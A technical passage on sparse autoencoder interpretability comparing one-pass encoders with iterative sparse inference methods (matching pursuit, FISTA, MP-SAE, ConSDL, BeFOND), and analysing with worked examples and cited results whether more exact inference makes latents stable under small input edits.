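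Latents far above the threshold flip less often. In the Gemma Scope check, 1.5% of the latents with the largest margins, whose scores had been more than 7.5 above the threshold, became inactive. A slight disturbance can't account for these flips. The paraphrase may have removed the feature, or a more specific latent may have absorbed it.

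## Matching pursuit and other iterative inference methods

A one-pass encoder scores every atom against the whole activation. An iterative method scores the atoms repeatedly, each time subtracting what the code already reconstructs, which lowers a latent's score for anything another latent accounts for. This removes interference if the method has chosen the right atoms, but wrong choices cause new errors. Autoencoders trained with iterative encoders often reconstruct activations better, but the results for their latents are mixed, especially on language models. None of the studies that trained them reports how often a latent flips between an input and a slightly altered version of it.

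### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit builds a code one atom at a time. It keeps a residual $r$, which is the part of the activation that the code doesn't yet explain. With atoms of length one and the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ left out, the steps are:

1. Set every latent to zero and set $r = h$.
2. Compute the score $d_j^\top r$ of every atom and choose the atom $i$ with the highest score $c$.
3. Add $c$ to the value of latent $i$.
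4. Replace $r$ with $r - c\,d_i$.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the residual is small enough or after a fixed number of rounds.

The original algorithm chooses the largest absolute score and allows negative values. The version used in sparse autoencoders chooses the largest score, so latent values don't go below zero.

After step 4, the score of any atom $j$ is

$$d_j^\top (r - c\,d_i) = d_j^\top r - c\,(d_j^\top d_i)$$

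The chosen atom's own score becomes zero. Every other atom's score changes by $c$ times its overlap with the chosen atom, which is the interference that a feature of strength $c$ in that direction would cause.

How much interference this removes depends on how accurate the code is so far. Suppose that the dictionary is correct and the activation is exactly $Df$, where $f$ holds the true feature values. For a partly built code $z$, the scores are

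$$d_j^\top (h - Dz) = (f_j - z_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} (d_j^\top d_i)\,(f_i - z_i)$$

In a one-pass encoder with the transposed dictionary, feature $i$ interferes in proportion to its full value $f_i$, while in an iterative method it interferes in proportion to the error $f_i - z_i$. If latent $i$ has the right value, this interference disappears. If the method has activated latent $i$ although the feature is absent, the error is negative, and the method subtracts interference that the feature didn't cause.

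### Orthogonal matching pursuit

The value that matching pursuit gives an atom can contain interference. Suppose two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and their features have strengths of 1 and 0.8. The first atom scores $1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.4$, and matching pursuit subtracts all of it. This leaves the second atom with a score of 0.6 instead of 0.8. The original algorithm corrects the values over many further rounds, some with negative steps. The version without negative steps stays at $(1.4,\ 0.6)$.

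Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by refitting. After each choice, it recomputes the values of all the atoms chosen so far by least squares:

$$z_S = \arg\min_{v}\ \|h - D_S v\|_2^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen atoms and $D_S$ contains only those atoms. In the example, the refit after the second choice gives exactly $(1,\ 0.8)$. It also makes the residual perpendicular to every chosen atom, whereas matching pursuit guarantees this only for the most recent one.

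Solving a least-squares problem after choosing each atom is slow. Gradient pursuit instead takes a gradient step on the coefficients of the chosen atoms, which requires less computation and gives a similar result.

### FISTA and related methods

FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, doesn't choose atoms one at a time. It minimises the sparse coding objective by adjusting all the latents in every round:

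$$y = z^{(t)} + \beta_t\,\big(z^{(t)} - z^{(t-1)}\big)$$

$$z^{(t+1)} = \max\!\big(y + \eta\,D^\top(h - Dy) - \eta\lambda,\ 0\big)$$

The first line moves the code further in the direction it was already moving, with a weight $\beta_t$ that starts at zero and approaches one. The second line is the proximal gradient step from the discussion of thresholds, with step size $\eta$. Without the first line, the method is called ISTA. Adding this momentum improves the convergence guarantee. After $t$ rounds, the upper bound on the gap from the best objective value is proportional to $1/t^2$, compared with $1/t$ for ISTA.

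The step size $\eta$ has to be small for a large dictionary. The standard guarantee requires $\eta$ to be at most one divided by the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$, and that eigenvalue is at least $n/d$. For 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, $\eta$ is therefore at most $1/32$.

FISTA can turn a latent on in an early iteration and off again later, while matching pursuit without negative steps never turns off a latent it has selected. But if the code that minimizes FISTA's objective has the wrong latents on, running FISTA for longer makes it more likely to return those latents.

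Two related methods minimise or approximate the same objective. Learned ISTA turns a fixed number of ISTA rounds into the layers of a network and trains their weights, so it needs far fewer rounds than ISTA. The locally competitive algorithm treats the latents as units that inhibit each other in proportion to how much their atoms overlap, and runs until their activity settles.

### Three atoms in a plane

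A small example shows how these methods can help and how they can fail. The atoms are

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad d_3 = (0,\ 1)$$

The second atom overlaps with the other two by 0.5 and 0.866. A one-pass encoder uses the transposed dictionary with a threshold of 0.6.

Suppose feature 1 is present at strength 1, so $h = (1, 0)$. The scores are $(1,\ 0.50,\ 0)$, and only latent 1 is on. An edit then adds feature 3 at strength 0.2, so $h$ becomes $(1, 0.2)$ and the scores become $(1,\ 0.67,\ 0.20)$. Latent 2 switches on even though feature 2 is absent, because feature 1 contributes 0.50 to its score and feature 3 contributes 0.17.

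Matching pursuit chooses atom 1 with a score of 1 and subtracts it. The residual is $(0, 0.2)$, on which atom 2 scores 0.17 and atom 3 scores 0.20, so matching pursuit chooses atom 3 and returns the correct code, $(1,\ 0,\ 0.2)$. If it ignored scores below 0.6, it would return only latent 1, which misses the weak feature but still avoids the false one.

Separate encoder weights could also avoid this particular error, but the row that responds to atom 2 and not to atom 1 is $(0,\ 1.15)$, and its output also rises by 1.15 for each unit of feature 3.

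FISTA makes the same mistake as the one-pass encoder on this edit. The code $(0.88,\ 0.23,\ 0)$ also reproduces $(1, 0.2)$ exactly, and its values sum to 1.12, less than the 1.2 of the correct code. For any penalty $\lambda$ below about 0.35, the sparse coding objective is lowest with latents 1 and 2 on. With a larger penalty, latent 1 is the only latent on, both before and after the edit.

Matching pursuit fails when feature 3 is stronger. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, then $h = (1, 1)$ and the scores are $(1,\ 1.37,\ 1)$. Matching pursuit starts with atom 2, which belongs to neither feature. The table shows the residual after each step.

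| Round | Chosen atom | Value added | Residual afterwards | New scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.37 | (0.32, −0.18) | 0.32, 0, −0.18 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.32 | (0, −0.18) | 0, −0.16, −0.18 |

No positive score remains, so the algorithm stops with the wrong latents and a small error. Subtracting atom 2 lowered atom 3's score by 1.18, so the true feature now looks absent. Orthogonal matching pursuit selects the same two atoms and then refits their values, which gives $(0.42,\ 1.15,\ 0)$. These values reproduce the activation exactly, but the latents are still wrong.

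This code also has the smallest sum of absolute values, 1.58 compared with 2 for the true code $(1, 0, 1)$. Both codes have two active latents, so counting those can't separate them either. The activation and the dictionary don't contain enough information to identify the true code.

When feature 1 has strength 1, matching pursuit picks the wrong atom first if feature 3's strength exceeds about 0.58. An edit that raises feature 3 from just below this value to just above it flips latents 2 and 3 together.

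### How many active features the guarantees allow

Orthogonal matching pursuit recovers every code with $k$ active features if

$$k < \frac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the coherence of the dictionary. This is the classical condition mentioned earlier, solved for $k$. It assumes an exact dictionary, no noise, and choices by largest absolute score.

The argument resembles the one for a one-pass encoder. Let $z_{\max}$ be the largest active value. Its atom scores at least $z_{\max}(1 - (k-1)\mu)$, and an absent feature's atom scores at most $k\mu z_{\max}$. So the first atom chosen belongs to an active feature if $1 - (k-1)\mu > k\mu$, which rearranges to the condition above. After the refit, the residual is still a combination of the same $k$ atoms, so the argument applies again. The atoms already chosen now score zero, so each step chooses a new one, and the code is exact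 after at most $k$ steps.

In each round, only the strongest remaining atom has to score higher than the wrong ones. In a one-pass encoder, the weakest active feature must do so despite interference from all the stronger ones, so the one-pass condition replaces $1/\mu$ with $z_{\min}/(\mu z_{\max})$. The table gives the largest number of active features that each condition allows.

| Coherence | Orthogonal matching pursuit, any range of values | One pass, equal values | One pass, fivefold range |
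|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 33 | 33 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

At a coherence of 0.05, orthogonal matching pursuit allows 10 active features, while the one-pass encoder allows only 2 if the largest value is five times the smallest.

Even the better guarantee is too weak for typical sparse autoencoders, which use dozens or hundreds of active latents. It covers only five active latents at a coherence of 0.1, the earlier figure for a random dictionary of realistic size. In the three-atom example, the coherence is 0.866 and the guarantee covers only one active feature, yet matching pursuit still found both features when the second was weak.

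### MP-SAE

An autoencoder can use matching pursuit as its encoder during training, so that the dictionary adapts to it. This design, called MP-SAE, has no separate encoder weights because every round of matching pursuit uses the transposed dictionary. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested it on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*.

With 1,000 latents, MP-SAE reconstructed the images better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders at every sparsity level tested, and it had about half as many weights. The atoms chosen in early rounds looked like whole digits, and later ones looked like pen strokes.

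Costa and colleagues found that the matching pursuit autoencoder's atoms overlapped more than those of other autoencoders across the whole dictionary, but the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. Subtraction should have this effect, because choosing an atom lowers the scores of its near-duplicates. A dictionary's coherence can therefore make the encoder's performance look worse than it is. Costa and colleagues cite earlier theory in which matching pursuit finds the right atoms in a highly coherent dictionary, provided large overlaps occur only within small groups.

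The companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), gives a reason to expect overlaps of this kind. Some concepts form a hierarchy, such as animals, dogs and particular breeds. The paper assumes that directions for concepts at different levels are perpendicular, while those at the same level may overlap. On synthetic data with this structure, MP-SAE preserved both patterns, while the other autoencoders distorted at least one of them. The paper also reports that MP-SAE found meaningful features in image models and image-text models, including features that a single linear projection can't detect.

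These experiments show that a matching pursuit encoder can learn structure that one-pass encoders miss. They don't establish that its choice of latents stays stable when an input is edited, because each score evaluates one dictionary over many separate inputs without comparing an input to its edited version.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Results are less favourable for language models. Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, trained MP-SAEs with 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with BatchTopK autoencoders and with Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size. All three types had the same average number of active latents, 85 in one comparison and 265 in the other.

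The MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction at both levels, but they scored below the other autoencoders on sparse probing, which tests whether one or a few latents can identify a known property of a text. Their scores were lower with both one latent and 16, on a collection of over 140 datasets.

They also had much more feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Chanin had expected less, since the design is meant to suit hierarchies, and suspects that absorption is an easy way for the more powerful encoder to improve reconstruction.

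The subtraction step can produce the absorption in the earlier example of "short" and "sharp". Let $s$ be the direction for words that start with S, and $q$ a perpendicular direction for the word "short". Suppose the dictionary contains $s$ and the blended atom $(s + q)/\sqrt2$. The activation for "short" is $s + q$, on which the blended atom scores 1.41 and the general S atom scores 1. Matching pursuit chooses the blended atom, and subtracting its contribution leaves no residual, so the general S latent stays off. The general latent is on for "sharp", which has no blended atom, so replacing one word with the other flips it.

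A one-pass encoder with the transposed dictionary and a threshold of 0.6 would keep the general latent on for both words. Matching pursuit is right to subtract the chosen atom's contribution when its overlap with another feature is accidental, but not when the atom contains that feature. The scores alone don't distinguish these cases. One-pass encoders can also learn absorption, but they have to encode it in their weights, whereas matching pursuit produces it automatically once the blended atom exists.

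Matching pursuit is also slow, because each round takes about as much computation as a full pass through a standard encoder and the rounds have to run one after another. Training an MP-SAE took around 24 hours, compared with about two for a standard autoencoder, and could take over 100 hours without a limit on the number of rounds. A variant with exactly 85 rounds per input trained more than three times faster than the standard MP-SAE, with slightly better reconstruction.

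Chanin advises against MP-SAEs as a first choice for interpreting language models, though he considers them promising for research and stresses that the evaluation wasn't rigorous. The evaluation covered one layer of one model, but a later study found the same weakness in two other models.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses actual activations as dictionary atoms. It goes through a set of prompts and adds the activations that matching pursuit reconstructs worst with the existing dictionary. This takes about 1% of the time and data needed to train a sparse autoencoder, and it worked on Llama 3.1 405B with a single consumer graphics card. Reconstruction was usually somewhat worse. An atom copied from one activation may contain several features, so a latent may not stand for one property.

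### Refinement and grouped encoders

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a more favourable conclusion about iterative inference. They blame the shared one-pass encoder for several known failures: the splitting of one feature across several latents, absorption, latents that never activate, and latents that activate too often. They report that these failures became significantly milder when they refined the encoder's code separately for each input or used no encoder.

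The improvement was not uniform. Reviewing the study in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) note that inference without an encoder increased splitting for a TopK autoencoder on Gemma and produced more dead latents for a standard one on Pythia, a family of small language models. Refinement improved reconstruction but barely changed how well BatchTopK latents did on probing tasks. However, both forms of iterative inference improved the selectivity of targeted probes on Pythia 160M.

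This doesn't directly contradict Chanin's result on absorption. ISTA, which Sun and colleagues used, updates all the latents together, while matching pursuit greedily selects one atom at a time. The dictionaries also differed.

Sun and colleagues also propose a less compute-intensive compromise, LocA-SAE, which replaces the single shared encoder with grouped encoders. It groups latents by angular variance, which measures how much the activations that switch on a latent vary in direction. This should keep the encoder from treating narrow and broad latents alike. According to Vafaii and colleagues, LocA-SAE eliminated dead latents on Gemma but did worse than a standard autoencoder on the same probes. It can adapt to different kinds of latents, but it doesn't remove interference as matching pursuit does, because it doesn't subtract explained atoms and rescore the rest.

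### ConSDL

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, use FISTA throughout training. Their method, ConSDL, aims for dictionaries that come out the same when training starts from different random weights. It repeats four steps:

1. For each activation, run FISTA with the current dictionary.
2. Keep the active latents and refit their values without the sparsity penalty, which corrects shrinkage. This step can't turn on a new latent.
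3. Find pairs of atoms that are active together and point in very similar directions.
4. Hold the codes fixed and update the dictionary to improve reconstruction, with a penalty on those similar pairs.

ConSDL recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings tested on synthetic data, including those with many rare features where other autoencoders failed. The data had 768 dimensions and up to 12,288 features, with about 60 active at once.

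The true features of real activations are unknown, so Choi and colleagues compared three training runs of each method on GPT-2 Small, Pythia 160M and two image models. Averaged over the four models, matched atoms from different runs had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and the matched latents' values had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the other methods, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best competitor on each measure.

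Removing parts of the method showed that it depends heavily on the refit. With FISTA alone on Pythia, 9,767 of the 12,288 latents never activated, and the correlation between runs was 0.17. Adding the refit left no dead latents and raised the correlation to 0.73, but 3,191 atoms were near-duplicates of others. The penalty on similar pairs then eliminated these near-duplicates while slightly reducing consistency. More exact inference was therefore not enough by itself. FISTA was minimising the intended objective, but the sparsity penalty distorted the values used to learn the dictionary.

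Choi and colleagues also repeated the probing comparison. The table shows how well the single best latent identified a property. Each autoencoder had 12,288 latents, with about 128 active. Higher scores are better, but the image and text scores use different scales.

| Method | CLIP (images) | DINOv2 (images) | Pythia 160M (text) | GPT-2 Small (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
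| TopK | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| MP-SAE | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

MP-SAE was competitive on images but clearly worst on text, which supports Chanin's result. ConSDL, which is also iterative, matched the one-pass methods on text. Iterative inference in general therefore doesn't explain MP-SAE's weakness on text, and the greedy choices of matching pursuit are a more likely cause.

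Agreement between training runs doesn't measure flips, because even if two runs learned identical dictionaries, replacing a word with a synonym could flip the same latents in both. The study also doesn't show whether its gains carry over to models with billions of parameters.

### Explaining away

Vafaii and colleagues treat each latent as a yes-or-no question and estimate the probability $p_j$ that its feature is present. Their method, BeFOND, starts with an initial estimate and updates the log-odds $u_j = \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$ over several rounds. For atoms of length one and noise of unit variance, the update rule simplifies to

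$$\frac{du_j}{dt} = d_j^\top h - \sum_{i \neq j} (d_j^\top d_i)\,p_i - \tfrac12 - \beta\,(u_j - u_j^0)$$

The first two terms are the atom's score minus the interference expected from the other features. The $\tfrac12$ is the midpoint between the readings for an absent feature (0) and a present one (1). The last term pulls the log-odds back towards $u_j^0$, which reflects how common the feature is, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this pull.

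The subtraction implements explaining away, in which evidence for one cause makes another less likely. Rain or a sprinkler could have made the grass wet. If the roof is also wet, rain is more likely and the sprinkler less so, even though the roof gives no direct information about the sprinkler.

Vafaii and colleagues prove that one-pass encoders generally can't compute the exact probability that a feature is present. In their model, features are independent and either present or absent, and the activation $h$ contains Gaussian noise. If a feature's atom overlaps with another atom that isn't parallel to it, no function of one linear projection of $h$ equals this probability on every input. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK, because whether a TopK latent is on depends on all the other scores. Like O'Neill and colleagues' theorem, the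 result concerns exact values, so it doesn't establish how often a one-pass latent would be on the wrong side of a cutoff.

An experiment on synthetic data suggests that subtraction matters. Without interactions between latents, the learned atoms became less accurate as the true features overlapped more. Restoring only the interactions that suppress other latents recovered much of the accuracy. Restoring only those that strengthen other latents caused almost every latent to turn on.

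On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where Chanin had tested MP-SAE, BeFOND did better than one-pass autoencoders. With 524,000 latents and 50 million training tokens, its best single latents identified text properties with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka autoencoder. On RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents alters one attribute in the model without disturbing others, it scored 0.827, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK. The differences in accuracy were smaller when probes used five latents, and the ranking of the methods on other probing measures varied with the number of latents.

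It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from iterative inference, because BeFOND also has a new rule for updating the dictionary, which compensates for the small number of training examples that rare features provide. Another iterative method in the comparison also estimated probabilities separately for each input but updated its dictionary with Adam, a standard optimiser. It reached only 75.1% accuracy and 0.685 on RAVEL, below the one-pass autoencoders. The two iterative methods may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that much of BeFOND's advantage on Gemma comes from how it learns the dictionary.

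## Whether more exact sparse inference gives steadier latents

Iterative methods can come closer than a one-pass encoder to the best sparse code. In theory, this should reduce flips when the active atoms point in clearly different directions, but it can add flips when some atoms are nearly parallel. Exact inference stops a latent from responding to changes in the other active features, though it can make the latent respond more strongly to other changes.

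### Accuracy and stability

Accuracy is how close a code is to the true feature values $f$. Stability is how little the code moves when the activation moves. An encoder that returns zero for every activation is perfectly stable and useless. Very high accuracy, on the other hand, does bring a kind of stability. If the codes $z$ and $z'$ for two activations are each within $\epsilon$ of the true values, then

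$$\|z - z'\|_2 \le \|f - f'\|_2 + 2\epsilon$$

So a nearly perfect code moves only about as much as the features do.

However, exact inference doesn't guarantee a small $\epsilon$. The code that minimises the objective can be far from the true values, and it can change quickly as the activation changes. Measuring reconstruction can't replace a stability test either. Huang and colleagues found that their TopK latents became less steady as reconstruction improved, and they recommend reporting reconstruction and stability separately.

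### Two nearly parallel atoms

Suppose two atoms in a plane lie 4 degrees above and 4 degrees below the horizontal axis, and a small edit moves the activation from $(1,\ 0.01)$ to $(1,\ -0.01)$, a distance of 0.02. The table compares several ways of computing the code. The fourth column is the distance the code moves divided by the distance the activation moves.

| Method | Code before | Code after | Relative movement | Flips |
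|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best code with one atom | (0.998, 0) | (0, 0.998) | 71 | 2 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | (0.998, 0) | (0, 0.998) | 71 | 2 |
| Matching pursuit, two rounds | (0.998, 0.008) | (0.008, 0.998) | 70 | 0 |
| Exact L1 inference, $\lambda = 0.1$ | (0.52, 0.38) | (0.38, 0.52) | 10 | 0 |
| Transposed dictionary with ReLU | (0.998, 0.997) | (0.997, 0.998) | 0.1 | 0 |

If the code can use only one atom, exact inference picks the one nearer to each activation, so both latents flip. Neither latent would flip if an encoder kept the first atom for both activations. That encoder's amortization gap on the second activation would be only 0.0014 (measured as half the squared error), and closing this gap causes the flips.

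The transposed dictionary with ReLU is the steadiest method here, with each score changing by only 0.0014. It is also the least accurate, because it turns on both latents at nearly full strength and so makes the reconstruction about twice as long as the activation.

L1 inference, which minimises the sparse coding objective with the sum of absolute values as the penalty, splits the activation between the two atoms. If both features are present, their strengths are 0.57 and 0.43 before the edit and 0.43 and 0.57 after it, so L1 inference turns on the right latents. But the edit still moves the code ten times as far as it moves the activation.

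### Why the one-atom code jumps

Neither atom alone reconstructs the activation exactly, and this contributes to the jump. Let $r$ and $r'$ be the reconstruction errors before and after an edit. If both codes have at most $k$ active latents and the dictionary has the restricted isometry property for $2k$ atoms, then

$$\|z - z'\|_2 \le \frac{\|h - h'\|_2 + \|r\|_2 + \|r'\|_2}{\sqrt{1 - \delta_{2k}}}$$

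This follows from the triangle inequality and applies however the codes were computed. In the one-atom example, each error has length 0.06 and the denominator is 0.099, so the code can move by up to 1.4, which is how far it actually moves.

Better reconstruction therefore helps limit how far a sparse code can jump, provided the atoms are different enough. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) modified the TopK autoencoder to lower its reconstruction error and make its dictionaries approximately satisfy restricted isometry. They use "stability" to mean agreement between training runs, but both changes would also tighten the bound on how far a code can jump.

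The bound is too loose to be useful for many autoencoders. A TopK autoencoder that explains 66% of the variance leaves an error about 58% as large as an activation's typical distance from the mean. With two errors of that size, the bound permits a large change in the code even if the activation barely changes.

### What exact inference ignores and what it amplifies

Let $S$ be the set of active latents, $D_S$ the matrix of their atoms, and $\mathbf 1$ a vector of ones. With non-negative values, exact L1 inference gives

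$$z_S = (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}(D_S^\top h - \lambda \mathbf 1)$$

As long as the same latents stay on, each active latent's value is a linear function of the activation. The reading direction $r_j$ for latent $j$ is a row of $(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}D_S^\top$, and its inner product is 1 with the latent's own atom and 0 with every other active atom. Changes in the strengths of the other active features therefore don't affect the latent's value.

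The drawback, as with separate encoder weights, is a longer reading direction. Its length is at least one, whereas the transposed dictionary uses $d_j$, which has length one. So the most harmful small change of a given size moves an active latent under exact inference at least as much as it moves the latent's score under the transposed dictionary.

For two active atoms with cosine similarity $c$, the reading direction has length $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The table shows both sides of the trade-off.

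| Cosine similarity | One-pass response to a change of 1 in the other feature | Exact response to an unrelated change of typical size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 7.09 |

Exact inference has a response of 0 in the first situation, and the transposed dictionary has a response of 1 in the second.

Suppose an edit changes the other feature's strength by a typical amount $t$ and also causes an independent, unrelated change of typical size $\epsilon$ along each direction. The one-pass score then typically moves by $\sqrt{c^2t^2 + \epsilon^2}$, and the exact value moves by $\epsilon/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. Exact inference is steadier when

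$$t > \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

The change in the other feature has to be only 1.15 times as large as the unrelated change at a similarity of 0.5, but about seven times as large at 0.99.

For 100 active atoms with random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the reading directions are only about 1% longer than the atoms, so exact inference removes interference with almost no downside. But this calculation assumes inference has found the right latents, and it doesn't cover edits that change which features are present.

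### The feature starvation argument

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, use the instability of L1 inference to explain why many latents die during training. They treat a standard sparse autoencoder as an attempt to imitate L1 inference in a single pass, and argue that the target changes too fast for a one-pass encoder to follow.

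How rapidly it changes depends on the smallest singular value of the active atoms, $\sigma_{\min}(D_S)$. This is the shortest reconstruction that any code of length one on those atoms can produce. While the active set stays the same, the formula for $z_S$ implies

$$\|\Delta z\|_2 \le \frac{\|\Delta h\|_2}{\sigma_{\min}(D_S)}$$

In the two-atom example, $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.099, which gives the factor of 10 in the table. As the atoms become parallel, $\sigma_{\min}$ approaches zero and the factor grows without limit.

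When an activation changes, a ReLU encoder's code changes by at most $\|W_{\text{enc}}\|_2$ times as much, where $\|W_{\text{enc}}\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the encoder matrix stretches any vector. The encoder therefore needs very large weights to match a target code that changes very steeply with the activation. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training keeps the weights moderate, so it instead pushes the scores of unstable latents below zero. These latents then receive no gradient and stay off permanently.

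If this is right, a one-pass encoder is smoother than the inference it approximates, and that smoothness causes part of the amortization gap. Closing the gap could then make the code less stable.

The argument has two weak points. With a fixed dictionary and a unique best code for every activation, the L1 code can be very steep but is continuous and piecewise linear, although Chaudhry and colleagues call it discontinuous. A one-pass encoder can also follow a steep target if training gives it long enough rows. In the example, the rows $(0.50,\ 7.17)$ and $(0.50,\ -7.17)$ with suitable biases reproduce the L1 code exactly while both latents are on. The claim that training avoids such rows relies on gradient descent's general tendency to keep weights small.

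The smoothness also depends on the activation function. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) assumes that small changes in the activation cause proportionally small changes in the autoencoder's output, and notes that this holds for functions such as ReLU. It doesn't hold for JumpReLU or TopK, whose latent values can jump.

### What the squared penalty guarantees

The remedy that Chaudhry and colleagues propose, the adaptive elastic net autoencoder, adds a penalty on the squared latent values:

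$$\tfrac12\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_i w_i |z_i| + \lambda_2\|z\|_2^2$$

The weights $w_i$ are small for latents that are often active, which reduces shrinkage, and large for latents that rarely are. With the weights and the dictionary fixed, they prove that the best non-negative code satisfies

$$\|\Delta z\|_2 \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\lambda_2}}\,\|\Delta h\|_2$$

The proof compares the optimality conditions for the two activations, which gives

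$$\|D\Delta z\|_2^2 + 2\lambda_2\|\Delta z\|_2^2 \le \|\Delta h\|_2\,\|D\Delta z\|_2$$

For any numbers $a$ and $b$, $ab - b^2$ is at most $a^2/4$. Applying this with $a = \|\Delta h\|_2$ and $b = \|D\Delta z\|_2$ shows that $2\lambda_2\|\Delta z\|_2^2$ is at most $\|\Delta h\|_2^2/4$, which is the stated bound.

The bound holds for any dictionary, even one with identical atoms. How much it helps depends on $\lambda_2$. For Llama 3.1 8B, Chaudhry and colleagues used $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, which allows the code to move up to 35 times as far as the activation. In the example with two atoms, this setting lowers the factor only from 10.1 to 9.9. A penalty 50 times larger would halve the factor to 5, but a strong squared penalty also favours spreading the activation over similar atoms, which makes the code less sparse.

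The theorem concerns the best code for the new objective. The trained autoencoder still uses a linear map followed by ReLU, so the theorem doesn't limit how far its latents move. Even a limit on movement wouldn't rule out flips, because a latent at 0.01 can reach zero after a small change.

The experiments measured dead latents, reconstruction and dictionary geometry, and didn't compare the codes of original and altered inputs. On Llama 3.1 8B with about 128 active latents, the results were:

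| | TopK | Adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | 80.3% | 39.3% |
| Variance explained | 65.6% | 46.9% |
| Atom overlap, median | 0.100 | 0.087 |
| Atom overlap, 90th percentile | 0.438 | 0.218 |
| Largest overlap | 1.000 | 0.989 |

The percentiles appear to describe each atom's overlap with its nearest neighbour. Most TopK latents were dead, so the median mainly reflects atoms that the autoencoder never used. That share is probably higher than in ordinary use, because Chaudhry and colleagues left out the extra training loss that usually revives dead latents.

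The new method's atoms overlap less, which should make exact inference steadier, but its larger reconstruction errors allow bigger jumps in the latents. The largest overlap is still almost 1, so both dictionaries contain near-duplicate atoms. L1 inference would be very sensitive to small changes in any activation where both atoms of such a pair are active.

### The encoder gap

Exact L1 inference has its own version of a margin, called the encoder gap. Mehta and Gray introduced it in 2013, and Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) used it in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* to prove that small perturbations can't change a classifier's decision. The encoder gap describes the exact code for one activation, with no learned encoder involved, and a large gap is desirable. It is unrelated to the amortization gap.

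The exact code has reconstruction error $r = h - Dz$. Every active atom satisfies $|d_i^\top r| = \lambda$, and every inactive atom satisfies $|d_i^\top r| \le \lambda$. The difference $\lambda - |d_i^\top r|$ measures how far an inactive latent is from turning on. The encoder gap $\tau_s$ is the $(s+1)$-th smallest of these differences over all latents. If exactly $k$ latents are active, their differences are zero, so $\tau_k$ is the difference for the inactive latent closest to turning on.

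Sulam and colleagues show that if $\tau_s > 2\nu$, no perturbation of length up to $\nu$ can turn on any of the $n - s$ latents with the largest differences. The perturbation directly changes $d_i^\top r$ by at most $\nu$, and it also moves the reconstruction by at most $\nu$, which changes $d_i^\top r$ by at most another $\nu$. Under the same condition, the whole code moves by at most $\nu/\sqrt{1-\delta_s}$.

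This keeps inactive latents off, but an active latent can still turn off. To rule out flips in either direction, we can set $s = k$ and require every active latent to exceed $\nu/\sqrt{1-\delta_k}$.

In the example with two atoms and $\lambda = 0.1$, both latents are on, so only the second condition matters. The smaller value is 0.38, which guarantees that no movement shorter than 0.037 causes a flip. The shortest movement that causes one is 0.053. With the transposed dictionary as the encoder and a cutoff of 0.1, a flip takes a movement of about 0.90, so this less accurate encoder is far steadier here.

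Sulam and colleagues replace the constant $\delta_s$ with an upper bound based on overlaps between atoms. For 100 active latents and a coherence of 0.05, the simplest bound is $99 \times 0.05 \approx 5$, which is too large to be useful because the constant has to be below one. But when $s = k$, both codes use only the latents in $S$, so $\sigma_{\min}(D_S)$ can replace $\sqrt{1-\delta_k}$. This takes only a small calculation per activation and would make the test practical for a sparse autoencoder.

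### Experiments with sparse coding networks

Sulam and colleagues tested their guarantee on synthetic data with 120 atoms in 100 dimensions and a coherence of 0.054. They trained a classifier on the exact sparse codes and altered the inputs with a gradient attack. Attacks within the guaranteed limit never changed the predicted class, as the theorem requires, and the limit was somewhat conservative.

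They also trained a classifier on MNIST digits, with a penalty on overlap between atoms. On 200 test images, its certified accuracy (the share of images classified correctly with a guarantee against attack) was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, a standard method that adds noise to the input. The guarantee can only cover perturbations up to length $\lambda/2$, which was 0.10 in one model and 0.15 in the other.

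These dictionaries are much easier to work with than those of sparse autoencoders. The synthetic one had only 1.2 times as many atoms as dimensions, and the MNIST one had 256 atoms for 784-pixel images, while the dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B had 32 times as many atoms as dimensions. A classifier can also give the same answer after several of its latents have flipped.

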